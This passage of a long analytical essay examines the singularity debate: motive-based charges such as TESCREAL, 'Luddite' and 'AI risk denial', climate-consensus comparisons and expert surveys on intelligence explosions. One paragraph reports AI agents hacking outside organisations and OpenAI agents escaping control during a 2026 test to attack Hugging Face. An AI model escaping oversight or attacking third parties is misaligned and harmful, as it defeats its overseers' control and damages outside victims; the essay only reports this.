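An executive who is raising money has an obvious reason to exaggerate. This should reduce our confidence in claims that outsiders cannot check, such as Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research AI leads, but not in arguments that anyone can examine. The growth model gives the same result for a given value of r no matter who does the calculation, and Good published his argument decades before companies sold chatbots.

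Money also does not easily explain the advocates who want AI research to stop. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, contrasts Yudkowsky, who wants to pause the research indefinitely, with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thinks delaying AI will cause deaths it could have prevented. Both expect AI to transform the world. A commercial motive would fit Andreessen well, but Yudkowsky's proposal would ruin the industry.

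Advocates have made the same accusation in reverse. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) argues that AI researchers and companies find it hard to accept that their product may be dangerous because their careers and stock options depend on its development. Both accusations could be true of the same company, which might overstate how powerful its systems will become in order to attract investors, and understate the danger in order to avoid regulation. Announcements that superintelligence is both close and safe would serve both aims, so they call for particular caution.

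### The TESCREAL bundle

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, have made the most developed political charge. They grouped seven movements and beliefs under the acronym TESCREAL:

- **Transhumanism**, the view that people should use technology to enhance themselves.
- **Extropianism** and **cosmism**, which both look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds.
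- **Singularitarianism**, the expectation of superhuman intelligence in the medium term.
- **Rationalism**, a community founded by Yudkowsky that tries to reason and decide better.
- **Effective altruism**.
- **Longtermism**, which holds that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

According to DAIR's summary of a paper by Gebru and Torres, the ideals behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI or better, come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes of that movement remain widespread among the people building AGI. They also argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that the developers talk about "safety" to avoid accountability.

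Much of this could be true without having any bearing on whether the hypothesis is correct. The people who first hoped machines would design better machines have no effect on whether machines can. The alleged harms are a reason to oppose what the companies are doing, whether or not a singularity is coming.

One of the paper's claims does concern what advocates believe. In the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but cannot properly test an undefined one like AGI for safety. If so, advocates who fear AGI have another reason for fear. Forecasters also need a definition, because nobody can tell whether a prediction of AGI by 2030 has failed without knowing what would count as AGI. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes disagreement among researchers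 about what AGI is and what risks it carries. The growth model avoids some of this problem because it requires only that AI can do AI research.

Brennan thinks the acronym has some use. An outsider listening to Yudkowsky and Andreessen might notice shared assumptions that the two men never discuss, just as a medieval peasant learning about American politics would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common, such as their belief in elections. But Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly warns that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, may overestimate how uniform their target is.

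Torres also fears that longtermists will sacrifice living people for the sake of trillions who may never be born. Brennan replies that climate policy also mostly benefits people who do not exist yet, and that longtermists who accept Ord's estimate for climate change have reason to do much more about it. They put AI first because they think it is more likely to cause extinction. Brennan concludes that the disagreement is almost entirely about facts rather than philosophy.

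That goes a little too far. Two people who agree that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% may still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it because they value future generations differently. But discussing longtermism cannot settle whether the chance is 1%.

Opponents can find embarrassing origins for almost any position. Gebru and Torres traced the origins of advocates' ideas, and a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has since traced Gebru and Torres's own language about millenarian movements to theological debates of the early and middle twentieth century.

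### Luddites and other names

Some critics accuse advocates of fearing technology rather than worshipping it. In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, announced the nominees for its annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed textile machines. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said the award exposed how "misunderstood self-interest or misbegotten ideology" can hold back progress (ITIF 2015). The ten nominees included states that had banned red-light cameras and "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse, among them Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The "alarmists" won a public vote with 27%.

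Atkinson did not believe that the winners were Luddites. In the ITIF (2016) announcement, he called Musk and Hawking pioneers of science and technology and admitted that few people had invested as much in AI research as Musk. He complained that talk of doomsday would frighten policymakers and the public, who might then support less research. His argument concerns the effects of the warnings, not their accuracy. If the warnings were correct, less enthusiasm for building the machines might be a good thing. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* called the award "dumb" and objected that not all innovation is good.

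Musk also appears on Horgan's list of billionaires who have taken up the singularity. One critic therefore places him in a cult of technology, while another accuses him of encouraging people to fear it. Both accusations concern his belief that AI will become extremely powerful, but describing his feelings about that belief does not refute it.

Yampolskiy collected dozens of the names critics have used for people who worry about AI, including "crypto-religious", "luddite", "paranoid", "technophobic", "megalomaniacal", "alchemists" and "AI weenies". Some, such as "pseudoscientific" and "vacuous", criticize the theory, but most describe the supposed character or mental state of the people who hold it. Yampolskiy also quotes critics who wrote that only a person unable to understand human intelligence could imagine a computer with more wisdom than a human, and who said shortly afterward that they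 did not intend to insult anyone.

The list is one-sided, since he was defending the people insulted, and it mostly gives single words without their context. A critic who wrote "nonsense" may have gone on to explain why at length. Nearly all the names are aimed at people who fear AI, so the list is better evidence of how critics of AI risk talk than of how critics of the singularity hypothesis argue. The insults also have no bearing on whether arguments such as Walsh's and Thorstad's are sound.

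## How advocates came to call critics deniers, and how critics answered

Advocates also have unflattering explanations for why critics disagree with them. The best known is that critics are in denial, and some advocates have compared them to people who deny climate change. Yampolskiy used the term "AI risk denier" as early as 2015. Writers have since applied "denial" to doubts ranging from whether ChatGPT is any good to whether a superintelligence could kill everyone.

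### Eden and the climate "debates"

Eden wrote his 2016 report soon after ITIF gave its Luddite Award to the "alarmists". He complained that such attacks treated the whole subject as illegitimate and gave people the "largely inaccurate" impression that experts disagree about whether it matters. He compared the dispute to "the so called 'debates' on climate change and genetic engineering", implying that the public sees a controversy where specialists mostly agree.

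However, Eden claimed agreement only about "the timeframe of human-level AI", which concerns the third of the five claims in the dispute, that human-level AI is near. Experts could agree on a date and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion would follow. The comparison would be much stronger if he had claimed agreement about the explosion.

Eden also concluded that the debate "hasn't ended; it has barely begun", and that it was entirely unclear how much more intelligent machines would soon become. Nobody could reasonably say this about whether people are warming the planet. He was harshest on critics who attacked the plots of films like *The Terminator* as if researchers had proposed them. Those critics misunderstood the hypothesis, but they weren't denying an established fact.

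### Russell's "kind of denialism"

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that "a kind of denialism is emerging" among AI researchers, some of whom even deny that their field can achieve its long-term goals (quoted in Yampolskiy). He compared them to a bus driver who drives toward a cliff with all of humanity on board and promises that the bus will run out of gas first.

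In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from the book, Russell gave the example of a major report on the future of AI in which the AI100 organization stated that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". He believed this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He found no argument for the statement in the report and suspected that the researchers were uniting to defend their field against what they saw as an attack.

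Russell was right to ask for an argument. But the sentence includes the word "probably", and because it begins by mentioning movies, "a race of superhuman robots" may mean the robots of science fiction. One unsupported sentence is also weak evidence of denialism in a whole field.

Most of the "denial" in Russell's article concerns the fifth claim, that superintelligence would be dangerous. Some of his examples are very poor arguments, such as that superhuman AI is harmless because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Others are more serious, and Russell answered them at length. Kelly had argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees survive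 only because people let them.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that if astronomers discovered an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. This is a good reply to the view that distant dangers can wait, but it doesn't help show whether the danger exists, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and nobody can make a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

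Russell therefore used "denial" for almost any argument that the problem isn't real, including some that he granted in the book were "more substantial" than wishful thinking. He also went too far in claiming that sceptics "have not even tried to explain" why superintelligence will never be developed. The Bringsjords and Bello had already tried, by arguing that human minds might be able to do things no computer can.

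### Yampolskiy's definition

Yampolskiy made the comparison with climate change denial explicit in 2021. He called his paper *AI Risk Skepticism* but listed "AI Risk Denialism" among its keywords, and he used both terms throughout. He defined AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk", a definition he adapted from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. He added that many deniers call themselves sceptics, and that denial is often "implicit", as when people accept the science but do not act on it.

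The definition applies only if the doubt contradicts a consensus. Yampolskiy cited open letters, industry coalitions and new research centres as evidence of one. But elsewhere in the paper he described it as the consensus "of the AI Safety community", and he acknowledged that most mainstream AI researchers had been sceptical. When critics cited that majority's opinion, he replied that scientists do not vote on facts, and that if every mathematician believed 2 + 2 = 5, they would all be wrong. This is true, but it undermines his definition, because if most experts can be wrong, contradicting them is not enough to make someone a denier.

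Yampolskiy argued that denial of climate change had dangerously delayed government action and that denial of AI risk could delay safeguards in the same way. He thought AI might leave even less room for delay. Climate change resembles a slow takeoff, with temperatures rising by a few degrees over a century. The equivalent of a fast takeoff would be a rise of 100 degrees in a week.

This is a good reason not to wait for proof, because nobody could respond in time once such a rise had begun. But the analogy also weakens the charge of denial. A climate denier has to explain away a century of measurements of gradual warming. Doubting a takeoff beforehand is more reasonable, because one that lasts a week might produce no measurements until it was almost over.

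Yampolskiy, who made the most detailed comparison with climate denial, considered it "pure denialism" to deny the risks of AI systems that already exist. But he thought people who doubt the risks of future superintelligent systems could reasonably be called sceptics, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test machines that don't exist yet. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion either, so by his own reasoning the comparison does not apply to critics of the singularity hypothesis.

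He did not always keep to this distinction. He introduced "AI Risk Deniers" as an extreme group who reject any concern about AI, then immediately gave the example of a 2009 panel of AI experts. The panel had reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about a large-scale loss of control, which by his definition made its members sceptics rather than deniers. He later wrote that a "sharp mind" would find it hard to study the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced, which leaves little room for the reasonable scepticism he had allowed.

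### His classes of sceptic

Yampolskiy sorted sceptics into six classes:

- **Non-experts**, such as psychologists and web developers who comment on AI safety.
- **Wrong experts**, who know AI but not AI safety. He compared them to experts on cement, who do not necessarily know where a building needs emergency exits.
- **Professional sceptics**, who question extraordinary claims of every kind.
- **People who have not read the literature** on AI risk.
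- **People who have met only weak arguments** for the risk, or who have found a flaw in one scenario and dismissed all the others.
- **People with a conflict of interest or a bias**, such as researchers whose careers depend on AI.

His classification leaves out people who study the best arguments and find a mistake in them, as Thorstad believes he has done. Even the classes it does include contain people with real arguments. Its example of a professional sceptic is Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who objected that every doomsday scenario requires a long series of steps and fails if any one of them does. His profession has no bearing on whether this objection is right. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole scenario has only a 33% chance, though that would still be terrifying.

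Yampolskiy also listed about 35 objections to worrying about AI risk. Together, they contradict all five claims in the dispute. Some people say AI does not exist, while others say superintelligence is impossible, too far away, or certain to be benevolent. But one group on his list could accept all five claims. They believe superintelligence could replace humanity and think this would be good. They disagree with Yampolskiy about what is valuable, so calling them sceptics about the risk is misleading.

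His replies were mostly brief. He answered the objection that self-improvement will run into limits by saying that limits do not matter if they lie above the human level. But a limit only slightly above the human level would still prevent superintelligence. He told people who consider superintelligence almost impossible that even the tiniest probability becomes important when multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe". By that reasoning, people would have to prepare for any catastrophe they could imagine, however implausible. This second reply might be an argument for caution, but it is not evidence that superintelligence is coming.

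Yampolskiy called the sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings" and credited earlier sceptics with restraining AI researchers' overoptimistic predictions. He also disclosed that he would benefit if the field of AI safety flourished.

### Fear of being replaced

The futurist David Wood was more interested in what critics feel. In Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, he began with his own side's bad habits, including exaggeration, false certainty about dates and complacency about risks, which he called the "Singularity Shadow". He thought critics made a reasoning error when they used these faults to dismiss the whole idea.

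He then argued that at least some critics also have an emotional motive. Drawing on Ernest Becker's book *The Denial of Death*, he suggested that people dread the extinction or displacement of humanity much as they dread their own deaths, and so welcome any argument that AI is overhyped, resembles earlier technologies or will be easy to switch off. He thought some also want the human mind to be too special for a machine to match, perhaps because of a religious faith they no longer hold.

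Wood did not name or quote any critic who reasons this way, and admitted that people rarely spell the thought out, which makes his account very hard to test. Proudfoot had used the fear of death to explain why advocates believe in the singularity. If the same fear can lead people either to believe in it or to deny it, we cannot use that fear to decide which side is right. Wood wanted people to assess the arguments without letting fears and desires distort their judgement.

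He also equated the singularity with the arrival of AGI. In that sense, a critic who expects human-level AI next year but no intelligence explosion is not denying the singularity.

### The label moves to present AI

In late 2025 Louis Rosenberg, the chief executive of Unanimous AI, published an essay called *The rise of AI denialism* in the online magazine Big Think. Like Wood, he attributed the denial to fear. He developed the idea in a VentureBeat article, *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, where he wrote that society was in collective denial, the first stage of grief, because people might soon lose "cognitive supremacy" to machines.

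But Rosenberg was mostly objecting to doubts about present AI. After OpenAI released GPT-5 to mixed reviews in the summer of 2025, commentators had declared that progress was slowing, that the industry was a bubble and that AI produced "slop". He replied that AI was far more capable than most computer scientists had predicted five years earlier. He also cited a McKinsey finding that 20% of organisations already got tangible value from generative AI, and a Deloitte survey in which 85% had increased their AI investment in 2025.

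Rosenberg was right that progress had not stalled, since models from 2026 have done better than those from 2025 at tasks such as making research decisions. His business figures are less convincing, because companies also invest heavily during bubbles, and a critic could reasonably ask about the organisations that had not yet got any value from AI. More importantly, the industry could be a bubble even if AI is extremely capable, because investors can overpay for a technology that works.

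Rosenberg has also warned about superintelligence for more than a decade, and he wants people to prepare for AI systems that manipulate them. He argued the case against AI in a public debate described in Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI and XR* (2026).

In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk distinguished three forms of denialism in the press. Some articles dismiss AI as incompetent, others call it a "stochastic parrot" that only matches patterns, and others argue that it will have little effect on the economy.

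Mounk called the first form of denial the purest, and it comes closest to deserving the name. He quoted a *New Yorker* essay in which Jia Tolentino criticized AI while acknowledging that she had never used ChatGPT. Someone who calls chatbots useless at everything but refuses to try one is avoiding evidence that is easy to get. However, Mounk overstated his case when he wrote that AI rivals "all but the most gifted humans" in most fields, just after admitting that chatbots invent quotations when they cannot find real ones.

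The "parrot" argument is different because it concerns how AI works. Mounk accepted that language models predict the next word, but replied that a system that does weeks of skilled work in seconds will change the world regardless of how it works. He added that human experts may also rely on pattern matching. A programmer who works on AI objected in the comments that people learn very little by rote beyond the alphabet and the times tables. Neither established how closely human thinking resembles what language models do, so it is too early to call either view denial.

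Mounk's case was weakest against people who doubt AI's effect on the economy. He conceded that the promised productivity gains had not appeared, which he attributed to organisations being slow to adapt to new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world slowly for much the same reason. Mounk also called it "at best an open question" whether new jobs will replace the old ones, as they have after earlier inventions, so disagreeing with him about the answer is not denialism.

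At the end of the essay, Mounk admitted that he was convinced of AI's importance but found it hard to act on this belief. Under Yampolskiy's broad definition of implicit denial, he might count as a denier himself.

In *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, the philosopher Benjamin Bratton wrote that most forms of AI denial differ from climate denial, in which people invent "facts" to protect their view of the world. But he thought "more than a few" are similar, because these denialists pick convenient examples and change their standards to avoid admitting that their opponents might be right. He also acknowledged that some denial had been useful, since determined criticism of earlier approaches to AI had helped lead researchers to deep learning.

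Bratton used Marcus as his example, describing a "Marcus Loop" in which a critic says AI cannot do something, says it does not count once AI does it, predicts that the technology will fail, and then calls it harmful when it succeeds. The accusation would be fair if someone documented it with dated predictions and later excuses, but Bratton gave only a joking summary that Marcus had considered deep learning six months from exhaustion since 2015. People can also change their objections for good reasons. A critic who once thought AI would fail may sincerely come to think that its success is harmful.

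### Which claims critics are supposed to deny

| Accuser | What critics supposedly deny | Claims involved |
|---|---|---|
| Eden | Experts mostly agree on when human-level AI will arrive | 3 |
| Russell | Human-level AI is possible, and superintelligence would be dangerous | 2 and 5 |
| Yampolskiy | AI is dangerous, especially the AI that already exists | 5 |
| Wood in Transpolitica | Machines could match human minds and transform or replace humanity | 2 and 5 |
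| Rosenberg in VentureBeat | AI is highly capable and will soon outperform most people | 1 and 3 |
| Mounk | AI is highly capable and will transform the economy | 1 |
| Bratton | AI is real and intelligent | 1 |

The singularity hypothesis depends on the fourth claim, that human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence, but none of these accusations is mainly about it. Yampolskiy's list of objections includes the impossibility of self-improvement, but he conceded that doubts about future superintelligence are scepticism rather than denial.

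The accusation of denial is most plausible for the first claim, because anyone can test present AI. But a person can dismiss present AI and still accept the singularity hypothesis, as Vinge did in 1993. A critic's refusal to admit what ChatGPT can do would therefore be no evidence that the critic is wrong about an intelligence explosion.

### Climate comparisons in 2026

In 2026 the argument turned to the dangers of AI after several companies disclosed that their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a technology company. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* argues that these incidents prove people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively.

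Yampolskiy called it pure denialism to say that existing AI cannot be dangerous, and the incidents make that position very hard to defend. But they are much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion. The Nation acknowledges that the agents were coordinated and persistent but did not display superhuman intelligence.

Opponents of regulation also compared AI with climate change, but they did so to dismiss the warnings about AI. On 14 September President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "hoax" and wrote that the people warning about AI were the same people who had warned about climate change. Several right-wing commentators made similar comparisons, according to The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*. Ben Shapiro, for example, said the warnings reminded him of predictions that the ice caps would disappear and the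 polar bears would drown.

Trump's comparison doesn't help in assessing AI. People could use it as a reason to take warnings about AI more seriously or to ignore them, depending on whether they accept climate science. Those who call both dangers hoaxes are wrong about climate change, but they could be right to reject a particular prediction about AI.

The journalist Robinson Meyer instead compared the AI industry with the oil company Exxon. Robson's *Artificial insinuations* quotes Meyer's article to attack it. According to Robson, Meyer recalled that Exxon's scientists had warned its executives about global warming by the early 1980s. The company later tried to convince the public that the science was unsettled. In this comparison, the denier is a company that knows its product is dangerous, rather than an academic who doubts a theory.

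Robson objected that any conspiracy to hide climate change had failed, since everyone had been discussing it for 30 years. But a company can try to mislead people and fail. A better objection is that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly called for a slowdown two days before Trump's posts, whereas Exxon's executives, in Meyer's account, chose not to warn the public.

The newsletter writer onepercentrule, in *AI And The Merchants of Doubt*, called the analogy with the tobacco and climate disputes "tempting and treacherous". The writer argued that tobacco companies spread doubt when scientists already knew enough about smoking, whereas people are arguing about AI while companies are still building it. Yampolskiy had given much the same reason for describing doubts about superintelligence as scepticism rather than denial.

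### How critics answered

Richard Stevens, a lawyer, answered Rosenberg in *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, published in Mind Matters in January 2026. He defined denialism as the systematic rejection of established facts despite overwhelming proof. Stevens argued that Rosenberg began by accusing critics of denialism but then described denial, a common reaction to something frightening. Critics who are frightened may still be right. Stevens also complained that Rosenberg's Big Think essay named no denialists, and he called the label a way of "poisoning the well", or prejudicing readers against people before hearing their arguments.

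This is a good answer to Rosenberg. It works less well against Russell, who named his opponents and replied to their arguments, or against Mounk, who at least quoted Tolentino. But Stevens's question about which established fact critics reject applies to all the accusers. He gave examples of real denialism, such as claiming that AI does not exist or never improves. Few serious critics of the singularity hypothesis say anything like this.

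Stevens belongs to a centre at the Discovery Institute and has written that software is evidence of intelligent design. Yampolskiy had predicted that people who doubt evolution would be more likely to doubt AI risk. Some readers may distrust Stevens because of his views on evolution, but they can check for themselves whether Rosenberg named his opponents.

An advocate can criticize a particular person harshly without relying on a label. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander called the psychologist's public writing on the subject "dishonorable", but he first tried to answer four of Pinker's arguments against superintelligence. Pinker can reply to those answers more easily than anyone can reply to a claim about what unnamed pundits secretly fear.

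The linguist Emily Bender (2026) answered both Rosenberg and Ethan Mollick in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*. Mollick, a business school professor, had said that critics who call AI a scam were missing from the discussion about how to reduce its harms. Bender replied that she and Alex Hanna had written a book, *The AI Con*, to draw attention to those harms. She also rejected the idea that opponents of AI are frightened or uninformed. In her view, they are fighting a project whose premises they don't accept, including the premises that AI is inevitable and that it has promise.

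In reply to Rosenberg's claim that AI will soon be everywhere and that "Denial will not stop this," she argued that whether AI spreads depends partly on what people decide to do. Activists can block data centres, workers can resist automation, and governments can regulate. People who try to stop AI from spreading are not denying that it is happening.

But Bender did not answer the accusation that critics underestimate what AI can do. When Mollick invited critics to test AI on the hardest tasks they could find, she refused, saying it was not her job to test companies' products for them. That is reasonable for someone who opposes the products because of how companies make and use them, but less so for someone who also claims they don't work well, because sceptics are supposed to stay open to better evidence.

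In *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, Singal accused Bender and Hanna of letting their moral outrage affect their judgement of how useful AI is. His example was Bender's suggestion that a journalist who wanted to understand the fall of Rome should ask a librarian rather than a chatbot. He then had to apologise to librarians for making their work sound much too simple.

Bender also questioned whether "AI" is a thing at all. She meant that companies use one impressive name for many kinds of automation, and that this makes the harms harder to see. Her question sounds like one of Stevens's examples of genuine denialism, but she was not claiming that chatbots do not exist. Someone can accept her criticism of the category and still agree with Mounk about what a particular chatbot can do.

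Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that journalists accepted the industry's fears too easily after an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. The article cites Bender's complaint that the media ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". It concludes that the real counter-argument is about how the debate is framed rather than "the numbers or probabilities".

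Journalists should ask how a researcher arrived at a 10% chance of extinction, but asking is only useful if someone then examines the researcher's reasons. If those reasons are good, the danger is real no matter how badly journalists have framed it.

Rosenberg had mainly accused people of underestimating present AI, so neither Bender nor Stevens defended critics who doubt an intelligence explosion. Thorstad, at least, has described evidence he would take seriously, which is a better defence of those critics.

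## Whether experts agree, on climate change and on the singularity

Stevens asked which established fact the critics of AI reject. Climate change deniers reject the finding that human activity is warming the planet. A critic of the singularity hypothesis could be a denier in the same sense only if experts had established that human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence.

### Agreement about climate change

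For *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), John Cook and colleagues collected the abstracts of 11,944 papers on global warming or global climate change published from 1991 to 2011. Two volunteers independently rated each abstract by whether it endorsed or rejected the view that people are causing the warming. About two-thirds of the abstracts took no position, and 97.1% of the rest endorsed that view.

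The volunteers came from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, so they might have found what they hoped to find. As a check, Cook and colleagues asked the papers' authors to rate their own work. Only 14% of those contacted replied, but their ratings gave almost the same result, with 97.2% of the papers that took a position agreeing that humans are causing global warming. The authors also said that most of their papers took a position, even where the abstract had not mentioned it.

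Mark Lynas and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise for later research in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*. They drew a random sample of 3,000 from 88,125 papers published since 2012 and discarded those that were not about climate. Of the remaining 2,718, four were sceptical. Of the 896 that took a position, 892 accepted that people are responsible for climate change.

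The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the research for the world's governments, has strengthened its wording as the evidence has grown. In 1995 it wrote that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. In 2013 it judged it "extremely likely", meaning at least 95% probable, that people had been the main cause of the warming since the middle of the twentieth century. In 2021 it wrote, "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land." Government delegates, including those from countries that depend on oil exports, approve the summaries of these reports line by line.

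Part of the evidence is physics that anyone with the equipment can check. In 1859 the physicist John Tyndall began passing radiant heat through a tube filled with one gas after another. Oxygen and nitrogen let nearly all of the heat through, while carbon dioxide and water vapour absorbed much more. The rest of the evidence comes from measurements outside the laboratory. The air now contains about 50% more carbon dioxide than before industrialisation, and the stratosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed. Greenhouse gases would have this effect, but a brighter sun would warm both.

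Tyndall's tube experiment cannot show how much the planet will warm, because clouds, ice and oceans also respond. The IPCC's likely range for warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 2.5 to 4 °C. A scientist who argued for 2 °C would not be a denier, because the charge of denial applies to people who reject what scientists have settled.

Researchers have no comparable experiment for an intelligence explosion. The closest they have is the returns parameter, and estimates of it still include values both above and below 1.

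### Opinions about an intelligence explosion

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, chose the experts on the sceptical 2009 panel that Yampolskiy gave as an example of AI risk deniers. They doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion and wanted to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Their view was that of a selected group and predates the recent progress in deep learning, but it is the closest the field came in those years to an official statement on the subject, and it favoured the critics.

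Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed opinions in 2012 and 2013 and published the results as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked people to suppose that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions after that. The median estimates were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

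Only the first of these figures is very informative about an explosion, because thirty years of ordinary progress might also produce superintelligence. Of the 549 people invited to take part, 170 replied, and about two-thirds of them had attended one of two conferences, on artificial general intelligence and on the philosophy and theory of AI. People who go to such conferences probably take superintelligence more seriously than most AI researchers do. Müller and Bostrom also invited the 100 most-cited authors in AI, and the 29 who replied gave lower medians, 5% and 50%.

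The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times:

| Survey carried out | Responses | Response rate | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
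| December 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 |

The researchers asked some of the respondents to judge an argument close to Good's. In the wording of AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. In less than five years, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Respondents then chose how likely it was that the argument was "broadly correct". The 2016 answers come from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

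| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

Of the 299 people who answered this question in 2023, about 140 considered the argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be right, and about 87 considered it likely or quite likely. If they had agreed as closely as climate papers do, only about nine would have disagreed with the rest. A critic who thinks the argument is probably wrong holds one of the most common opinions in the field.

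The two distributions are almost the same. With 299 answers, chance alone could move each percentage by up to about five points, so the small differences are no sign that researchers changed their minds between 2016 and 2023, even though ChatGPT was released in that period. The median answer in 2022 was also "about even", as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

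AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers the results on dates and dangers but gives no figures for the intelligence explosion argument. The respondents answered in December 2024, when Claude led at most a tiny share of Anthropic's research.

Other respondents in 2023 had to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people, then estimate the chance that machines would be *vastly* better at all professions within two years. The median estimate was 10% for two years and 60% for thirty. In *Thousands of AI Authors*, Grace and colleagues conclude from all the answers that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the possibility substantial credence.

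The 10% is weaker evidence for the critics than it looks, because the question covers only the two years after machines can do every task better than people. Such machines must already be better at AI research, so if that research can cause an explosion, much of the explosion might happen before the two years begin. The question about the argument itself is a better test, but it concerns a tenfold acceleration of technology, which need not lead to minds far beyond human ones.

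Recent evidence is more limited. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as still divided over whether recursive improvement is possible, when it might come and how risky it would be. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers online, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 26% thought AI was already capable of recursive self-improvement, 35% thought this would take between 3 and 25 years, and only 3% said it would never happen. The poll is too small to rely on, but its respondents disagreed even about whether recursive self-improvement was already possible. Those who thought it was did not necessarily expect it to accelerate.

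### Opinions about dates

Eden compared the dispute to the climate debate because he believed that experts largely agreed on when human-level AI would arrive. AI Impacts ran its first survey in the same year as his report, and the results did not support this belief. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take 74.

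The answers also depend heavily on the question. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. These should be nearly the same event, but Portfolio reports that in the latest survey the 50% date was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. In 2016, the respondents from North American universities expected the AI researcher's job to be automated in about 124 years, fifty years after they expected machines to do everything. Either many researchers give little thought to these forecasts, or they understand the two questions very differently.

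So each date in the table deserves little confidence on its own. The change in the dates is more informative because AI Impacts repeated much the same question. The expected date moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, and most of that change came in the year after ChatGPT was released. Opinions about the explosion argument hardly changed over the years for which both sets of answers are available. Researchers can evidently come to think that powerful AI is much closer without becoming more convinced that it would improve itself explosively.

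The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate at predicting other events. In June 2026 it published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. For AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

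Neither forecast is about an intelligence explosion. Someone who expects general intelligence in 2050 may expect superintelligence in 2051 or never. Critics of the singularity hypothesis can therefore cite the panel only against the third of the five claims, that the singularity will come soon.

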